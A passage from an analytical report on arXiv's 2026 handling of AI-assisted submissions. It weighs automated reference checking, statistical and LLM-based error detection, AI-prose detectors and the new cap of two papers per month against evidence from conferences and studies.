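Moderators would also have to look at the papers with genuinely invalid references. If 1.61% of submissions had such a reference, as in the 2025 conference papers, that would add about 680 papers, for a total of roughly 2,000 a month, or about seven for each of arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators. At the pace of the research assistants who checked CiteVerifier's flags, the work would occupy about 13 people all month. Moderators could probably go faster, since the assistants were doing research and may not have worked on the checks full time. Even so, Kovanovic's human review would add considerably to the work of volunteers whom arXiv already describes as under strain.

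Moderators could save time by starting with papers that have several flagged references. *HalluCitation Matters* offers good evidence for this. Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, and two related conferences. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and they confirmed that 295 of these contained at least one hallucinated reference. The share with a hallucinated reference was 5% for papers with one flag, 14% for two, 41% for three and 61% for four. All ten papers with nine or more flags contained a hallucinated reference.

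If the researchers had checked only papers with at least three flags, they would have had 168 to check instead of 2,950, and more than half would have been genuine cases. But they would have found only 96 of the 295 affected papers. With such a cutoff, arXiv would focus its limited effort on the worst bibliographies and leave most isolated errors alone. That would be more lenient than the announced policy, under which a single invented reference might be enough for a ban.

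### What a database match does not prove

A match shows that a database has a record with that title, but the record may be false. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper on tricking language models with distracting prompts. The paper does not exist, but at least two other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues found a similar case, a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. A checker that accepts such records will pass the reference, and each new citation makes the work look more genuine.

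Careful authors also copy mistakes from databases. Sixteen papers in the GhostCite audit cite AugMix, a real method for training image classifiers, under the wrong title. The button that generates citations on OpenReview, the site that hosts many AI conference papers, gave the same wrong title. An author who copied the reference from there would have been flagged despite using a source that seemed authoritative.

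This kind of checker also cannot tell whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. That requires comparing the relevant passage in the paper with the citing sentence, which usually means having the full text. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that attempts this and sorts claims into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. Such tools can reduce misrepresentation of sources, but Tay says no method can guarantee a faithful summary. Their classifications also depend on interpretation, so they would be poor evidence for a ban.

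A nonexistent reference also does not prove that an LLM wrote it. Between 2020 and 2024, 0.89% of the papers in the GhostCite audit had an invalid reference, and the rate was about the same before ChatGPT's release and in the two years after. It rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the older kinds of error continued at their usual rate, they account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. Some of these references may point to internal documents that outsiders cannot find. A confirmed flag alone is therefore not the incontrovertible evidence that Dietterich's announcement requires.

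Some flags come with better evidence. In one paper from ACL 2025, Sakai and colleagues found a reference to a preprint by "Y. Zhang and Others" whose arXiv identifier, ending in 12345, belongs to a different paper. Another reference, in a paper from the related conference EMNLP, described a preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". arXiv is well placed to catch the first kind of error because it can compare identifiers with its own records.

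### Conferences that checked references in 2026

Three AI conferences show how reference checking works in practice. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions and compared their references with several databases and web search results. The organisers report a "significant false positive rate". For example, the software flagged references to non-English papers when authors had translated the titles. Senior reviewers therefore examined the flags first, and the program chairs then checked every flagged reference, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

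ICLR shows that people can review flags on a large scale, but it had some 18,000 reviewers and does this once a year. In October alone, arXiv received more than twice as many papers as ICLR.

The program chairs of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Software flagged suspicious references, human experts confirmed that the works did not exist, and the chairs rejected more than 100 papers. The chairs treated a nonexistent reference as a violation whether a person or a machine had produced it, so they did not have to prove LLM use. The authors could resubmit their papers through the normal process.

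In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues had argued against such penalties. They recommended that authors get tools to check their papers before submission, and that conferences ask for a correction when they find only a few hallucinated references. The chairs who rejected the 100 papers edited the conference proceedings in which *HalluCitation Matters* appeared that July.

EMNLP has announced a harsher policy for 2026. According to GPTZero, the company that supplies the software, the conference will check every bibliography entry, and senior organisers will verify the flagged ones. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected, and all its authors may become ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. This resembles arXiv's ban on co-authors, although it covers only one conference.

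All three conferences kept the human check that Kovanovic recommends. But they used software to find grounds for a penalty, while he suggests it as a possible alternative to a severe penalty. The two uses are compatible, because better detection would allow a milder penalty.

### Who should do the checking

Authors can often resolve a flag in a minute, much faster than anyone else, because they should already have the paper they cite or at least know where they found it. They also have suitable tools. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, a web application that checks up to 500 references a day for free, enough for about a dozen typical papers.

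Authors can also prevent many errors by having software copy the details of a reference from a database instead of having an LLM write them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for references in BibTeX, a format LaTeX users commonly use to store references. The models got 83.6% of the individual details, such as the year or page numbers, right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. They did much worse on recent papers (65.0% of details correct) than on famous ones (92.7%), even though they almost always searched the web.

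Rao and Callison-Burch then used an ordinary lookup program to retrieve the official record for each paper and had the models revise their references to match. The share of completely correct references rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct. Most of the original errors were missing or incomplete details, not invented papers, so they would not merit a ban. But correcting them before submission would spare moderators some false alarms.

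Careless authors are the least likely to run voluntary checks. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of respondents said authors were primarily responsible for the accuracy of references, yet many admitted to copying entries without checking them. Of the respondents, 70.2% strongly supported automated checks in submission systems, and only 3.2% opposed them. The survey had just 94 valid responses, and people who care about references may have been more likely to answer, but the results suggest few researchers would object if arXiv ran a checker itself.

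arXiv could run the checker when an author uploads a paper and show the results to the author before any moderator sees them. The author would correct each flagged reference, delete it or confirm that the work exists, perhaps with a link or a scan of the first page. Moderators would then need to look only at references that authors had confirmed but that the software still could not find. This would move most of the work to the people who created it. It would also be fairer, because at this stage a flag would be a private question. Kim and colleagues warn that a flag is otherwise "an accusation against a named author", and usually a mistaken one.

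Such a system would also give arXiv better evidence for penalties. An author who confirms a nonexistent reference after a specific warning can hardly blame a formatting accident or a faulty database. A ban would then be easier to justify than for a first error made without a warning, and arXiv would not have to prove that an LLM was involved.

The main drawback is that careless authors could satisfy the checker without reading their papers. They could delete the flagged references, or have an LLM replace them with real papers on roughly the same subject, and submit the rest unchanged. Readers would no longer waste time looking for nonexistent works, but they might find real ones that don't support the text. arXiv would also lose one of its few simple signs of neglect. Dietterich infers from a hallucinated reference that a paper went unchecked, which works only while authors have to find such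 references themselves. If software finds them instead, a clean bibliography doesn't show that anyone has checked the results.

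## Checking statistics and reasoning by software

In the text ScienceAlert republished, Kovanovic also suggests using AI for "quick sense-checks of things like a paper's statistical analysis". Ordinary programs have checked reported statistics for about ten years, and LLMs now check whole papers for errors, including their proofs and experimental designs.

### Recomputing reported statistics

The program statcheck tests whether the numbers in a reported result are consistent. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, which measures an effect relative to the noise in the data; its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size; and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so statcheck can recompute it without the data.

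Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 1.95, p = .03". Statcheck would flag the result, because a *t* of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .061. The difference matters because researchers conventionally call a result significant only if p is below .05. But if the researchers predicted the direction of the effect and ran a one-sided test, the correct p-value is half that, about .03, and the flag is a false alarm. *Statcheck*, an article on the website R-bloggers, explains that the program searches the surrounding text for phrases such as "one-tailed" but does not always interpret them correctly. Statcheck also depends on the American Psychological Association's strict reporting format, which physicists and mathematicians seldom use, so it could check few papers on arXiv.

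Statcheck's developers ran it on more than 250,000 p-values published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed the statistical conclusion. Many of the inconsistencies were probably copying mistakes, and some may have been false alarms.

GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, is simple enough to do by hand. If *n* people each give a whole-number answer, their mean must be a whole number divided by *n*. With 25 people, possible means are 0.04 apart. A mean of 3.48 is possible, because 87/25 = 3.48, but 3.47 would require the answers to add up to 86.75. The test works only for small samples, because with 100 or more people, every mean reported to two decimal places is possible.

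*The GRIM test* (2016) examined 260 psychology articles and could apply the method to 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. The cause may be harmless. If six of the 25 people left the question blank, the mean could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. GRIM would then have exposed incomplete reporting rather than a wrong result, but only the authors could confirm that.

### Finding errors with LLMs

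LLMs can examine papers in any format and comment on the argument as well as the arithmetic. They did this badly at first. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags were correct.

Newer models do much better. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published machine-learning papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. The researchers, three of whom work for the company Together AI, checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the company's system on 29 errors in proofs and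 equations from the collection by Son and colleagues.

Other researchers planted errors in papers and counted how many an AI system caught. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight arXiv subject areas, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used arXiv preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models on conference submissions. The table gives each study's best result, except that Alharbi's figure combines both models.

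| Study | Known errors | System | Errors caught | Flags judged false | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% | 16.8% | The researchers |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | Google's tool | 89.7% | Not measured | An LLM, audited by a researcher |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted in 24 papers | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured | An LLM |
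| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | Mostly LLMs |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13% | Mostly LLMs |
| Litvak | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured | An LLM, with spot checks |
| Alharbi | 145 planted | Two older models | 22.2% | Not measured | An LLM, with a human sample |

The highest figure, 89.7%, comes from a company testing its own product on a small set of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside the product, caught 55.2% of the same errors in a single attempt. The teams behind OpenAIReview and Skepthical also tested their own tools, though both are freely available. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, particularly if an LLM invented them. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid.

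Neither of the two commercial tools tested, Reviewer3 and Refine.ink, beat the best general-purpose model. Reviewer3, whose founder Natalie Khalil criticised arXiv's ban, caught 30 of Litvak's 100 errors and 26.5% of those planted by Nguyen and colleagues. It gives authors only a few high-priority comments, which puts it at a disadvantage in such tests. Refine.ink caught 57 of Litvak's errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at $0.30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding both commercial tools raised the total only to 93.

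The results for numerical errors are the most relevant to Kovanovic's suggestion. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the strongest systems caught roughly 80% to 91% of these errors, such as a percentage that did not match the figures behind it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 91% on the astrophysics papers by writing and running short programs to redo the calculations. With the same model and tools but only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no programs and caught 42%. An LLM therefore seems to check statistics best when it has detailed instructions and recalculates the results, roughly as statcheck does but without needing a fixed format.

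The leading systems were less reliable at checking mathematical reasoning. The panel judged 30% of their mathematical flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues. One of Alharbi's two older models caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, but neither noticed any sentences that reversed the direction of a trend.

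Missing information is even harder to detect. Even combined, Litvak's systems missed seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system flagged this possibility.

Models can also flag far too many papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models flagged "clear errors" in most articles from eight journals, and one flagged them in almost every article. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, and most of the flags the researchers examined were correct. Nearly every paper contains some slip, so a flag alone doesn't show that the work was careless.

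### Why these flags take longer to judge

A person can check whether a reference exists by looking for the work. Some errors in a paper's results are almost as easy to confirm. For example, the checker used by Bianchi and colleagues found a paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in the main text but 1,000 in a table. Other errors are harder to confirm. When the checker flagged a step in a proof about neural networks, a researcher had to construct a counterexample to establish that the theorem was false. Some false alarms also take mathematical knowledge to dismiss, as when text-extraction software dropped a square root sign and the checker reported a correct formula as wrong.

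Deciding whether a flaw in a method matters often takes judgement, and experts disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers had written some of the criticisms and AI systems the others. Two scientists independently rated 908 of them. They disagreed about whether a criticism was correct in 14% of cases, and about how significant it was in 40% of the cases where they rated significance.

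The scientists spent a little over seven minutes on each criticism, counting the double ratings. At that pace, checking AI flags would overwhelm arXiv's moderators. The checker used by Bianchi and colleagues raised an average of 4.7 flags per paper, or about 196,000 flags for the 42,152 papers that arXiv received in October 2026. Judging them all would take roughly 24,000 hours, or 80 hours a month for each of the nearly 300 volunteers. By comparison, each volunteer might have to look at about seven papers a month to check flags on references. The estimate is rough because machine-learning papers may not be typical and many small slips take less than seven minutes to confirm.

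Moderators could limit themselves to flags that the software marks as potentially serious. About 27% of papers in the sample by Bianchi and colleagues had such a flag, which would still mean some 11,000 papers a month at arXiv. Moderators would also miss some important errors, because the checker marked as potentially serious only 62 of the 86 confirmed mistakes that the researchers considered substantive.

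Even a confirmed error in a proof or analysis would rarely justify a ban under Dietterich's rule, because careful authors make such errors too.

### Trials at conferences

Conferences have tried AI feedback both before submission and during review. Google offered its tool to authors before the deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Jayaram and colleagues report surveys in which 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents said it had found theoretical gaps that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond, and nobody independently verified the errors they reported.

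The artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 went further and gave all 22,977 papers in its full review stage one AI review each, alongside the human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that producing them took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. In a separate test, the system caught 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

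The conference's survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Of those who rated the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors and dwell on minor points. Almost half of the committee members who responded agreed the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so these percentages may not represent everyone involved.

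Authors and reviewers must also read everything the AI writes. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, the AI missed few of the human reviewers' comments but added 4 to 54 per paper that matched none of them. Such comments are not necessarily wrong, since Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that 82% of the AI criticisms no human had raised were correct. But users of OpenAIReview complained most often about false alarms and trivial points.

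### A quick check or a substitute for review

The evidence supports Kovanovic's modestly worded claim. A quick check by a good model catches many numerical and statistical mistakes, costs less than a dollar and can help anyone able to judge its output. Judging that output is not quick, however, and a paper that passes may still contain serious errors.

Kovanovic does not propose replacing human reviewers, and the evidence does not support it. Most of these tests measure whether AI finds definite errors, while reviewers must also decide whether a study is original, important and well designed. The strongest evidence for replacement comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues. Criticisms by GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. But its criticisms were less often correct (86% against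 92%), and AI reviewers repeated one another more. When the researchers paired criticisms from different reviewers, 21% of pairs from two AI systems made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore give authors a narrower range of opinions. The researchers conclude that current systems are "complements to, not substitutes for" human reviewers.

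arXiv has no peer review to replace, so it could use such a tool differently. Jayaram and colleagues suggest building one into arXiv to give authors immediate feedback. As with references, authors could deal with the flags before a moderator saw the paper. But the Google researchers also acknowledge that such tools can remove a paper's obvious faults and make it look stronger than it is. Reviewers would then have to work harder to recognise weak papers, and so would arXiv's moderators, who read less closely.

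## What arXiv did from July to November 2026

arXiv was already screening submissions with software when Kovanovic suggested that AI systems do more of the checking. That software looks for AI-written prose, though, and arXiv does not appear to have added an automatic check of references since. Its main response to the growing flood of papers was a cap on how many each person may submit, which involves no AI at all.

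### Detecting AI prose and checking facts

A detector uses a passage's wording to estimate how likely it is that an LLM wrote it. A moderator can verify a reference checker's flag by searching for the cited work, but can't verify a detector's flag in the same way, because a finished text contains no record of how its author produced it.

Even a correct flag from a detector may not help much, because arXiv permits AI-written text that the authors have checked. Most flagged papers will also have sound references. In 2025, the detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 23.3% of arXiv's non-review computer science papers, while Xu and colleagues found an invalid reference in 1.61% of conference papers. Even if Pangram had flagged every paper with an invalid reference, only about 7% of the flagged papers (1.61/23.3) would have contained one. The two percentages come from different collections of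 papers, so 7% is a rough upper limit.

Readers' complaints, arXiv's other source of cases, can point to a specific fault, but they arrive only after the paper is public.

Dietterich conceded in May that arXiv's screening could be biased. One worry is that a detector will mistake the English of second-language authors for AI text. The available figures for good detectors are fairly reassuring. In Richard She's study, Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 biomedical papers from 2021, so its false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. At that rate, arXiv would wrongly flag roughly 125 papers in a month with 42,000 submissions. But the rate for one group could be higher than the average. Suppose one group wrote a tenth of all papers, and the detector misread 2% of that group's papers and none of anyone else's. The average would be 0.2%, and a test on 1,000 papers would still produce no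 false alarms about 14% of the time. arXiv's detector may also be less accurate than Pangram.

Even a perfect detector would treat these authors differently. In the same study, papers from South Korea were more than four times as likely as American ones to contain AI-written passages. If arXiv's authors have similar habits, such a detector would send South Korean papers for scrutiny that much more often, even when the authors had used an LLM only to improve their English.

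Scrutiny alone does not lead to a ban, but it affects who gets caught. If two authors each overlook one hallucinated reference, the one who also had an LLM polish the prose is more likely to be banned. Running a reference checker on every submission would remove this difference, although checkers are weaker on literature that is not in English.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv was slow to adopt new tools because of the work of testing them and installing them in a working system, "not the lack of possible tools and counters". New tools also have a short useful life, because AI improves and authors react to whatever arXiv does.

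This objection is stronger against detectors than against reference checkers, because LLM prose changes with each generation of models, while a nonexistent paper is missing from the databases whichever model generated the reference. arXiv would have to maintain a reference checker, but would not have to replace the checker's method whenever a new model came out.

By October, arXiv had moved somewhat closer to Kovanovic's position. Dietterich said arXiv was testing LLM-based moderation techniques but was still far from deploying them, according to 澎湃新闻.

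### The cap of two papers a month

On 1 October, Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's blog, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that each person could now submit at most two new papers per calendar month. arXiv also kept its limit of three active submissions at a time, which it has had since 2024. Moderators could already slow down individual authors, which Gault reports they had done at their own discretion.

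Boboris explained that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so moderators had to restrain only the few who were well above it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. The cap is a "stopgap" that limits the demands on moderators' time while arXiv works out what a reasonable rate is and improves its moderation tools.

The growth in submissions explains the urgency. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, points out that they have risen more since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when there were 17,271, than in all the years before it. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more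 than one for every five papers.

Submissions to cs.AI, the computer science category for artificial intelligence, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐's (2026) report on the announcement for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Gault gives the sixfold increase for all of computer science, which appears to be a mistake.

arXiv complained of three kinds of low-value paper: thin papers of narrow scope, dense AI-written papers, and "salami papers", which divide one study into several publications. None of these has to contain a hallucinated reference or any other proof of carelessness, so the one-year ban cannot reach many of them. They can also take very little time to write. 闻乐 recalls that Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction, used the AI tool Prism to write up an experiment he had never carried out.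 It took 54 seconds. At that speed, an author could produce a month's allowance in under two minutes, so the cap limits the number of such papers without making them any harder to produce.

The details of the rule affect who bears its cost. 闻乐 reports the following from arXiv's answers to common questions:

- The limit covers all subject categories together.
- A rejected paper counts, because moderators have already spent time on it.
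- A paper that its submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not count.
- Only the person who submits a paper uses up an allowance, so co-authors must agree on who that will be.
- Authors with a conference deadline or a backlog get no exemption. arXiv advises them to plan ahead.

Revised versions of existing papers do not count towards the two, although arXiv limits them to one a week after the fifth version.

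Because rejected papers count toward the cap, it also works as a mild penalty. When moderators reject a paper, its author automatically loses half of that month's allowance, without any finding of misconduct. This is close to what deterrence researchers recommend, since the penalty is small but certain. However, it has no effect on an author who had no other papers to submit that month.

### Objections to the cap

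Some researchers think the cap is too strict. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, sympathises with arXiv's moderators but objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time rather than researchers' output. Someone who uses AI tools and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days, and in Avasthi's view this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi had an LLM organise these objections into a blog post, then argued with it and revised the draft. arXiv permits this kind of checked AI use.

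Avasthi's objection is strongest for productive people who work alone, because they can post at most 24 papers a year. Members of a team can take turns submitting, which the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. A group of five could submit ten papers a month without breaking the rule. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland cited the same loophole as a reason to think the cap is too weak, according to 澎湃新闻. The loophole could also help paper mills, since every customer who buys a place on an author list is another possible submitter, though a first-time submitter would still need an endorsement.

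Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University, whom 澎湃新闻 also quotes, thought the cap would not hold back research, because producing two preprints a month already takes a lot of work. That is true of most researchers, but some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that they could explain their output. A fixed cap applies equally to someone who has finished several long projects in the same month and someone who has generated several papers in an afternoon.

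The cap delays good papers, as Sigurðsson acknowledged in October, but so did the flood of submissions it was meant to reduce. In a statement that Gault quoted, Dietterich said that heavy submitters of low-quality work could delay other authors' papers for "days or weeks". When 澎湃新闻 reported on the backlog, nearly 4,000 papers were awaiting release, about four days' work at the moderators' usual pace.

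### Why October's record does not show that the cap failed

In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, 4.4% more than in September. Times Higher Education correctly reported that submissions had continued to rise "despite" the cap, but judging the cap's effect would require knowing how many papers would have arrived without it.

Submissions grew from about 26,000 in September 2025 to 40,363 a year later, an average of 3.7% a month. At that rate, October would have brought roughly 41,900 papers without the cap, close to the actual total. This doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because arXiv's growth is uneven. It received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July and then more than 40,000 in September, so an uncapped October could easily have been several thousand papers above or below the trend.

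The cap could also have worked as intended without changing the total much. It blocks only the third and later papers that a person submits in a month. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 people would each have submitted five papers. The cap would remove at most three papers from each person, or 900 in all, which is about 2% of September's total. Ordinary growth would more than replace them, but moderators would have up to 900 fewer papers from the people who submit the most.

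Some of those papers might still reach arXiv through a co-author's account or in a later month, so even a fall in October would not have proved that the cap worked. The common complication of authors rushing papers in before a new limit does not arise here, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect.

A better test would compare papers per submitter, rejection rates and waiting times before and after 1 October. It would also check whether co-authors of previously prolific submitters began to submit more after that date. arXiv has these records and could use them to help choose a permanent limit.

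### A few heavy submitters or many careless authors

The cap makes most sense if a few people cause much of the problem. Brian Nosek's informal evidence suggests they do, as does Dietterich's account of who takes up the moderators' time. Boboris says open repositories in general are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author. But Data & Society attributed most of arXiv's growth up to September 2025 to new submitters, and a cap of two papers a month would do little about newcomers who send one paper each. Both accounts could be right if heavy submission has become more common since then, but arXiv has not published figures that would settle the matter.

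Hallucinated references are spread much more widely. Most affected papers have only one or two. Yin and colleagues rejected the idea that a few offenders were responsible, although one person could post dozens of such papers.

These findings are compatible because they concern different faults, and a paper can be worthless without containing a hallucinated reference, or contain one and still be good. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. In a made-up example, 1,000 people submit papers to a server every month. In the concentrated case, 10 of them send 10 worthless papers each and the rest send one sound paper each. In the widespread case, everyone sends one paper, and 2% of the papers contain a hallucinated reference. The table shows how many problem papers would remain each month under three measures, if a reference checker caught 90% of hallucinated references.

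| Measure | Concentrated case: 100 worthless papers | Widespread case: 20 papers with a hallucinated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of two papers | 20 | 20 |
| One-year ban | 0 after ten bans, if the papers contain proof of carelessness | About 20, from different authors each month, unless the threat makes people check |
| Reference check at upload | Up to 100, with corrected references | 2 |

The cap removes four-fifths of the worthless papers without anyone having to judge them, but none of the papers with a hallucinated reference. The ban can remove heavy submitters entirely, but only if they leave proof in their papers. It has to deter widespread carelessness, because it removes only a tiny share of the authors who might make the same mistake next month. Only the reference check deals directly with widespread errors, and it does almost nothing about worthless papers whose authors are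 willing to correct their bibliographies.

Kovanovic's proposal to check references automatically therefore suits the problem he uses as his example better than the cap does, since the cap suits a different problem. arXiv has both problems, and the groups of authors involved overlap somewhat. Yin and colleagues found that authors who cite hallucinated works have become more prolific relative to comparable colleagues. The cap may therefore prevent some hallucinated references, but probably only a small share.

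An automatic check would create extra work for arXiv, which is under strain. If every paper with a false alarm led to a support ticket (about 1,350 a month at CiteVerifier's rate), the number of tickets would rise by about 15% from its September level.

### What other platforms did

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limited both the topics and the number of papers it accepted. In November 2025, it stopped taking most papers about AI, such as tests of AI models and theories about AI's future, but still accepted some empirical research on AI in society. Cohen (2026), who directs the server, writes that the pause lasted about three months. SocArXiv wanted to relieve its moderators, encourage authors to publish such papers elsewhere and give itself time to write an AI policy, which it released in March 2026. A ban on topics is a crude filter because it rejects careful work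 on AI and lets through AI-generated papers on other topics.

SocArXiv also limits each author to one paper a week. According to 澎湃新闻, Cohen told *Nature* that people sometimes have a good reason to upload three papers at once, but that several papers in quick succession are usually a sign of AI slop. SocArXiv's limit allows up to 52 papers a year, more than twice arXiv's limit, but it restricts bursts more strictly, since an arXiv author may submit two papers on the same day.

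The Center for Open Science, which Nosek directs, had already gone further than arXiv by indefinitely pausing submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints, in August 2025, as Cutts notes. Servers that particular research communities run on the same platform stayed open. Several journals and conferences have introduced submission limits like arXiv's.

These measures all reduce the number of papers people have to read, and none depends on AI to do the checking. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, favours an approach closer to Kovanovic's. He reports the same pressure at Figshare, a repository for research outputs, but argues that a shortage of checking capacity does not make more publishing bad in itself. He wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask anyone else to, and repositories to show each contribution's status clearly.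 Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI reviews, similarly urged preprint servers to expand their capacity with tools that verify references, inspect metadata and test whether a paper's code reproduces its results.
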